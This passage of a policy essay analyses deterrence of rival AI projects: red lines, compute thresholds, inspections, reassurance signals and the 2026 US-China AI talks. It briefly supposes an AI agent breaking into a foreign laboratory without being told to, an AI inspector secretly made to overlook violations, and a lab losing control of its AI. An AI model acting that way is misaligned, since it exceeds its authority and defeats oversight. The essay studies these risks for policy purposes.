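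*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) analyzes territorial disputes since 1918 and finds that states have gained land far more often by seizing it than by threatening another state into handing it over. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a grey area, either an island lying between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. Such gains were less likely to provoke war, and therefore more tempting. Altman's 2018 count includes 36 seizures of islands, and only one, Argentina's capture of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. No outside power fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these 36 cases.

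Altman also examines two Cold War crises in detail. In 1948 Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, so that the Western powers would have to fight their way through or give up. They flew supplies in instead, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting first. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly put missiles in Cuba despite American warnings, and Kennedy responded with a naval quarantine rather than an airstrike. In both crises, each side looked for something it could take or block without opening fire.

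Altman identifies four weaknesses that make a red line easier to get around. Iran's programme has examples of each, and so does AI research.

| Weakness of the line | Iran | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary: it differs little from points on either side | 20% enrichment rather than 25% | AI doing 90% of the research rather than 85% |
| Imprecise: its exact position is unclear | "Nuclear weapons capability" | A "destabilizing" project |
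| Incomplete: it leaves another route open | A 90% limit that ignores warhead design | A ban on recursion that ignores a large lead under human researchers |
| Hard to verify | A declared plant that inspectors have never seen | Automation inside an existing laboratory |

An AI laboratory that advances by salami slicing doesn't have to take anything from its rival, and the rival would have to strike first to stop it. If states are generally reluctant to strike first, Altman's findings suggest that they will tolerate many small steps towards a recursion.

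Not all states share that reluctance. A South Asian Voices review of Altman's theory argues that it fails for India and Pakistan because neither avoids using force when it sees an opportunity. Cyber operations may resemble the India-Pakistan case more than Berlin, since the United States and China already break into each other's networks. A government that let a rival automate its research for years without bombing a datacenter might still tamper with the rival's training runs.

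A clear announcement would help with only some of these weaknesses. Altman calls a clear declared policy "no panacea". Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, add that an adversary can ignore a red line, though they don't think governments should give up drawing them. They wrote this three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, as Russian troops gathered on the border.

### Why quiet successes are hard to count

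Any list of famous red lines leaves out most of the cases where a red line worked. If a government considers crossing one but decides against it out of fear, no crisis follows, and its officials have little reason to tell anyone.

Suppose 100 governments face an unclear red line. Twenty have no interest in crossing it, 60 want to but are too afraid, and 20 cross it. The line stopped 60 of the 80 governments that wanted to cross, or 75%, but nobody can calculate this without knowing how many of those that held back were afraid. Someone who studies only the 20 that crossed will conclude that the line never works, while someone who counts every government that held back as a success will put the success rate at 80%.

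The evidence on Iran has the same problem. American intelligence agencies judged that Iran stopped its organised work on a weapon in 2003, the year the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq. Iran's leaders may have stopped because they feared they would be invaded next, because their secret sites had been exposed, or because they decided they did not need a bomb yet.

Altman's figures for islands may also understate the risk of war, because states presumably choose the islands that look safest to seize. There was one war in 36 seizures, or about 3%, but the risk could be higher for an island picked at random.

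Dangerous failures can stay hidden too. Historians know how seriously the US government considered attacking China in 1964 because American archives are open, and the public learned of the near-interception of the Chinese ship in 2026 only because people talked to journalists. Other governments may have come just as close to an attack without outsiders finding out.

Successful deterrence in AI would be especially hard to see. If a company feared foreign sabotage and quietly decided not to let its models choose their own research problems, outsiders would see that people still chose the problems, but not that fear of sabotage was the reason.

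## Could the line be made clearer, and would that help?

Critics and defenders of MAIM have both suggested ways to make the line clearer. Each suggestion should be judged by whether a rival can measure a crossing, whether holding the line would stop the development that people fear, and how much harmless activity the line would also forbid. A line at intelligence recursion would forbid little harmless activity, because hardly any ordinary business needs fully autonomous AI research, but a crossing would be hard to measure because laboratories automate their work gradually. Most of the alternatives are easier to measure but would forbid more harmless activity.

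### Lines based on chips and computing power

MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. The threat of sabotage would then keep states from developing advanced AI at all, whereas MAIM would interrupt them near the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a similar idea before MAIM, calling in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

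| Line | Can a rival measure it? | Would it stop the feared development? | What harmless activity would it forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced AI chips | Fairly well, since few factories can do it | Slowly, because existing chips keep working | Much of the growth in ordinary AI services |
| Gathering more than a set amount of computing power | Well for large sites, poorly for small ones | At first, but less as methods improve | Large cloud and consumer datacenters |
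| Undeclared training runs above a set size | Only with access to records | No, but it gives warning | Little, if declared runs may go ahead |
| Full intelligence recursion | Poorly | Yes, if rivals have time to act | Almost none |

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. After two years the project needs about 11,000 chips, which is close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. After three years it needs about 3,700. A government could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would then forbid more and more ordinary datacenters, and violations would be harder to detect.

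MIRI accepts that an early line would delay some benefits of advanced AI. That delay also makes the line harder to enforce. In the earlier model, State A gains 100 by racing and 60 by stopping at a line at 60, so it stops only if it would lose more than 40 to sabotage. If the line is at 30, the loss has to be more than 70. An attack on chip supplies might do that much harm, since Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But many of the most advanced chips in American datacenters come from Taiwan. A Chinese threat against American chip supplies would therefore also threaten Taiwan, and could start the war over the island that both governments have so far avoided.

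Both countries have also already passed any low limit on computing power. A government that announced such a limit now would have to make its rival shut down datacenters, which Schelling considered harder than keeping an adversary from starting something. MIRI leaves open why states haven't gone beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. A likely reason is that neither government finds today's AI frightening enough, and if so, a threat to bomb datacenters over it would be hard to believe.

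Export controls limit a rival's computing power without sabotage. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in datacenters abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few because it was building up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The controls slow only one side, so they can't serve as a line that applies to both. They also give China a reason to make chips whose supply Washington can't cut off.

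### Milder answers to earlier signs

A government could avoid relying on one line by responding mildly to early signs and more severely to later ones, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. State B might ask for an explanation when State A orders an unusual number of chips, restrict exports if A refuses to answer, and tamper with a training run only when A's research needs hardly any people.

A graduated scale of responses makes salami slicing less rewarding. Suppose each step towards full automation is worth 5 to A, and B's response to the first step harms A by 2, to the second by 4, to the third by 6, and so on. A takes two steps and stops. If B had instead drawn a single line at step 7, A would have gone to step 6 however severe the threat. But B has to match the scale to how much A values each step. If each step were worth 11, A would continue to step 5.

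Mild first responses also make false alarms less harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, intelligence agencies flagged 95 harmless projects. If B sabotaged all of them and did 30 units of damage to each, the total damage would be 2,850. Suppose B instead asks each government for an explanation first, which does 1 unit of damage, and sabotages a project only if the answer is unconvincing. If that happens for one in ten of the harmless projects, the total damage falls to about 380. But B loses time by asking, and the government behind a dangerous project may lie convincingly.

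Early signs such as chip orders and new power lines are fairly easy to observe, so they make practical triggers for graded responses. Plenty of harmless activity would also trigger a response, but a mild one. Whether graded responses stop a recursion depends on B's willingness to keep escalating and on A recognising each response for what it is. A could mistake covert tampering for a computer fault, but not a question from an ambassador, so the early responses should probably be open.

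### Talks that narrow a vague line

Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to make a vague line clearer, and they want governments to tie their threats to concrete national security interests. A's diplomats might ask whether B would object to a laboratory where an AI chose the experiments but 50 people could still veto them. The answer would be more useful than an agreed definition of "destabilizing".

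Talks don't measure or stop anything themselves, so they have to produce a line that passes the tests. They also have to keep pace with the technology. In the earlier model, A holds back only if the trigger lies within 20 levels of where A expects it. Suppose each round of talks cuts A's uncertainty about the trigger by a third, but new kinds of AI increase it again before the next round. If they add 6 levels each time, the uncertainty settles at 18 levels before each round and 12 after it, and A holds back. If AI progress doubles in speed and adds 12 levels each time, the uncertainty settles at 36 before each round and 24 after it. A then races, even though the talks are just as frequent and each round still cuts the uncertainty by a third.

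Hendrycks and Khoja accept that any finer limits would also need verification.

### Three inspections or seven?

Two governments can agree on inspection in principle and still disagree about how much they need. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

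The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection.

Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a scientist. A calculation with invented figures shows why science couldn't settle how much to accept. Suppose seismographs record 20 suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

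| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Three inspections might satisfy a government that fears only a long series of secret tests, but even seven won't satisfy one that thinks a single test could be dangerous. AI may be closer to the second case, because one hidden project could be enough for a bid for dominance.

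### Inspecting AI projects

Daley sets out what a modest agreement on AI might require. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on certain chips, and ban undeclared runs above that threshold. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large datacenters would have to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what its consequences would be.

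Compliance could be measured fairly well, but the agreement would forbid little, since a declared run could go ahead. It would give B warning of a dangerous project without stopping it. It could also miss a recursion, which might use most of its chips to run thousands of AI researchers and relatively few to train any one model. The agreement would need help from other countries that host the relevant chips.

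Daley's main worry is that inspections reveal secrets, including weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. If the two sides restrict access to protect their secrets, some uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

AI inspectors might help. Hendrycks and Khoja list AI-assisted datacenter inspections among the measures that states could adopt, along with ways to verify where chips are. An AI could read all of a datacenter's records and report only whether the site had complied. It could also check every site, which would end any dispute over whether to allow three visits or seven. But Daley warns that better AI analysis, while improving detection, would also let an inspector infer more secrets from the same records. The two governments would also have to agree on who built the inspector, because B would worry that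 A's inspector had been made to overlook something, and A would worry that B's was a spy.

Even perfect inspections require the consent of the state being inspected. Daley thinks a state that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly has no reason to warn its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja would use the threat of sabotage to change that state's mind. Unless the rival can already see enough to make the threat credible, this runs into the circularity that MIRI complained of, because the threat would depend on the inspections it is meant to secure.

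### The costs of clarity

A rival can treat a clear line as permission for everything short of it. Suppose B announces that it will sabotage A's project at step 7 of the ten-step scale of research automation. A can hurry to step 6, prepare everything it needs for the next few steps, and wait. Iran did something similar after Netanyahu drew his red line. It kept its stock of uranium enriched to 20% below the limit but installed thousands more centrifuges.

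B can respond by drawing the line earlier. If B needs three months to detect and disrupt a dash, and A can advance one step a month, the line has to be at least three steps before the danger point. If the danger point is step 7, the line belongs at step 4 or earlier, which forbids steps 4, 5 and 6 even though B considers them safe. Imperfect inspections make a clear line work much like a slightly vague one, because they discourage A from going right up to it. If the line is at step 7 and B sometimes mistakes step 6 for step 7, A has reason to stop at step 5.

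A state that announces a line must act when its rival crosses it or lose credibility. Suppose an American company carelessly takes its research just past China's line. The crossing does China 10 units of harm, and retaliation for sabotage would do it 40. If China had announced no line, it would not respond. Since it did announce one, it will attack if it values its credibility at more than 30 units. If it values it at less, it will do nothing, and Washington will learn that the line was a bluff. President Johnson avoided this problem in 1964 by never announcing a line for China's nuclear program.

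A state can be clear about the forbidden act and vague about the response, as the United States is over Taiwan. China could then protest if a company crossed the line carelessly and save sabotage for a deliberate crossing. This would weaken the threat somewhat, because an optimistic rival would expect only a protest. But it seems better than being vague about both, since a cautious government would know what to avoid and no state would be committed to fighting over a small mistake.

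### How a leading state could reassure its rival

A state that is ahead could also try to give its rival less to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling", even if it became able to. They criticize Hendrycks and Khoja, who think states cannot trust a rival's assurances about superintelligence, for never considering whether a state could build that trust deliberately.

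Assurances that require no sacrifice are weak evidence, because an aggressive government would give them too. Patell and Guest therefore examine four kinds of costly signal. The table's examples of sunk and instalment costs are signals of resolve, which international relations scholars have studied far more than signals of restraint.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
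| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant state may not care what others think |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay them too |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | An aggressive state would pay them too |
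| Reducible costs | Immediately, but it gets some or all of the cost back by keeping its promise | Assets held in escrow, which it forfeits by trampling a rival | The deposit may have to be enormous |

In their model, sunk and instalment costs can't distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Both want to avoid a preventive war while they are still vulnerable, but the aggressive state has more to gain by surviving that period. Suppose the war would cost either state 50 and a convincing signal would prevent it. The restrained state would pay up to 50 for the signal. If the aggressive state expected to gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later, it would pay up to 150. A rival that sees a state pay 50 therefore learns nothing about which kind it is.

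A deposit works differently because the state loses it only by breaking its promise. With 120 in escrow, the aggressive state would lose a net 20 by trampling, so it would do better to keep its word. But if domination were worth 1,000, the deposit would have to exceed 1,000. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it also affects promises backed by reputation. A state that dominated the world might also be able to take the deposit back by force. A country's aims can change with its leaders too, so a sincere signal from one president may not reassure anyone about the next.

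The United States could go further and remove the option of trampling by building AI that couldn't or wouldn't help with it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Rivals would have to verify both that the known systems had this limitation and that no secret systems existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that didn't refuse. More modestly, developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would be only a signal, since developers can't yet make models follow such rules reliably.

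Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain about the danger. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could bring decisive dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first if so, and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 10%. If China would attack at any risk above 8%, the United States only has to reduce the 40% to 32%, and several weak signals together might achieve that. If China were certain of the first two, the United States would have to reduce the 40% to 8%.

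Restraint could also bring two governments' danger points closer together. In the earlier example, A puts the danger at step 7 and B puts it at step 5, because only B has to fear A's dominance. If B came to believe there was only a 50% chance that A would use its dominance against B, B's total risk at step 5 would fall from 12% to 7%, and its danger point would move to step 6. If B trusted A completely, both would put the danger at step 7.

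A government's good intentions don't reduce the risk that it loses control of its AI, so even a perfectly trusted government could provoke sabotage if it had a reckless laboratory.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments were discussing safeguards for the most powerful models. Bessent did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. That makes the talks rather fragile, since they might depend on a lead that China is trying to overcome. The White House said the meeting began a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things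 by stability.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries made more definite commitments. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a red line against "superintelligence" could now be understood in Washington as covering either all AI or only superintelligence in the usual sense.

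On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could one day provide a common measure for a line based on capability, though tests before release would miss models that a laboratory keeps for its own research. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

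A week later, neither government had said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The governments could borrow from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes as a frequently cited model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create it in 1987, and the American and Russian centres keep a line open around the clock.

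Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, AsiaOne reported. They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Two security experts had proposed more detailed rules before the September visit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. AsiaOne's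 *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

Jiang's plan also includes a military hotline, through which a government could explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. This could help if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory without being told to. But a government that had ordered the break-in could give the same explanation. The other side also might not answer the call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says they won't talk until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

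These agreements and proposals cover how armed forces use AI and what to do when it misbehaves, not what would trigger sabotage. MAIM needs governments to say how far a rival may develop AI. The new dialogue would be an obvious place to discuss that, and Stokes had urged Washington in August to open channels with AGI on the agenda. But even if both countries adopted all of Sisson's and Jiang's red lines, an American laboratory would still not know how much of its research it could automate before China tried to stop it.
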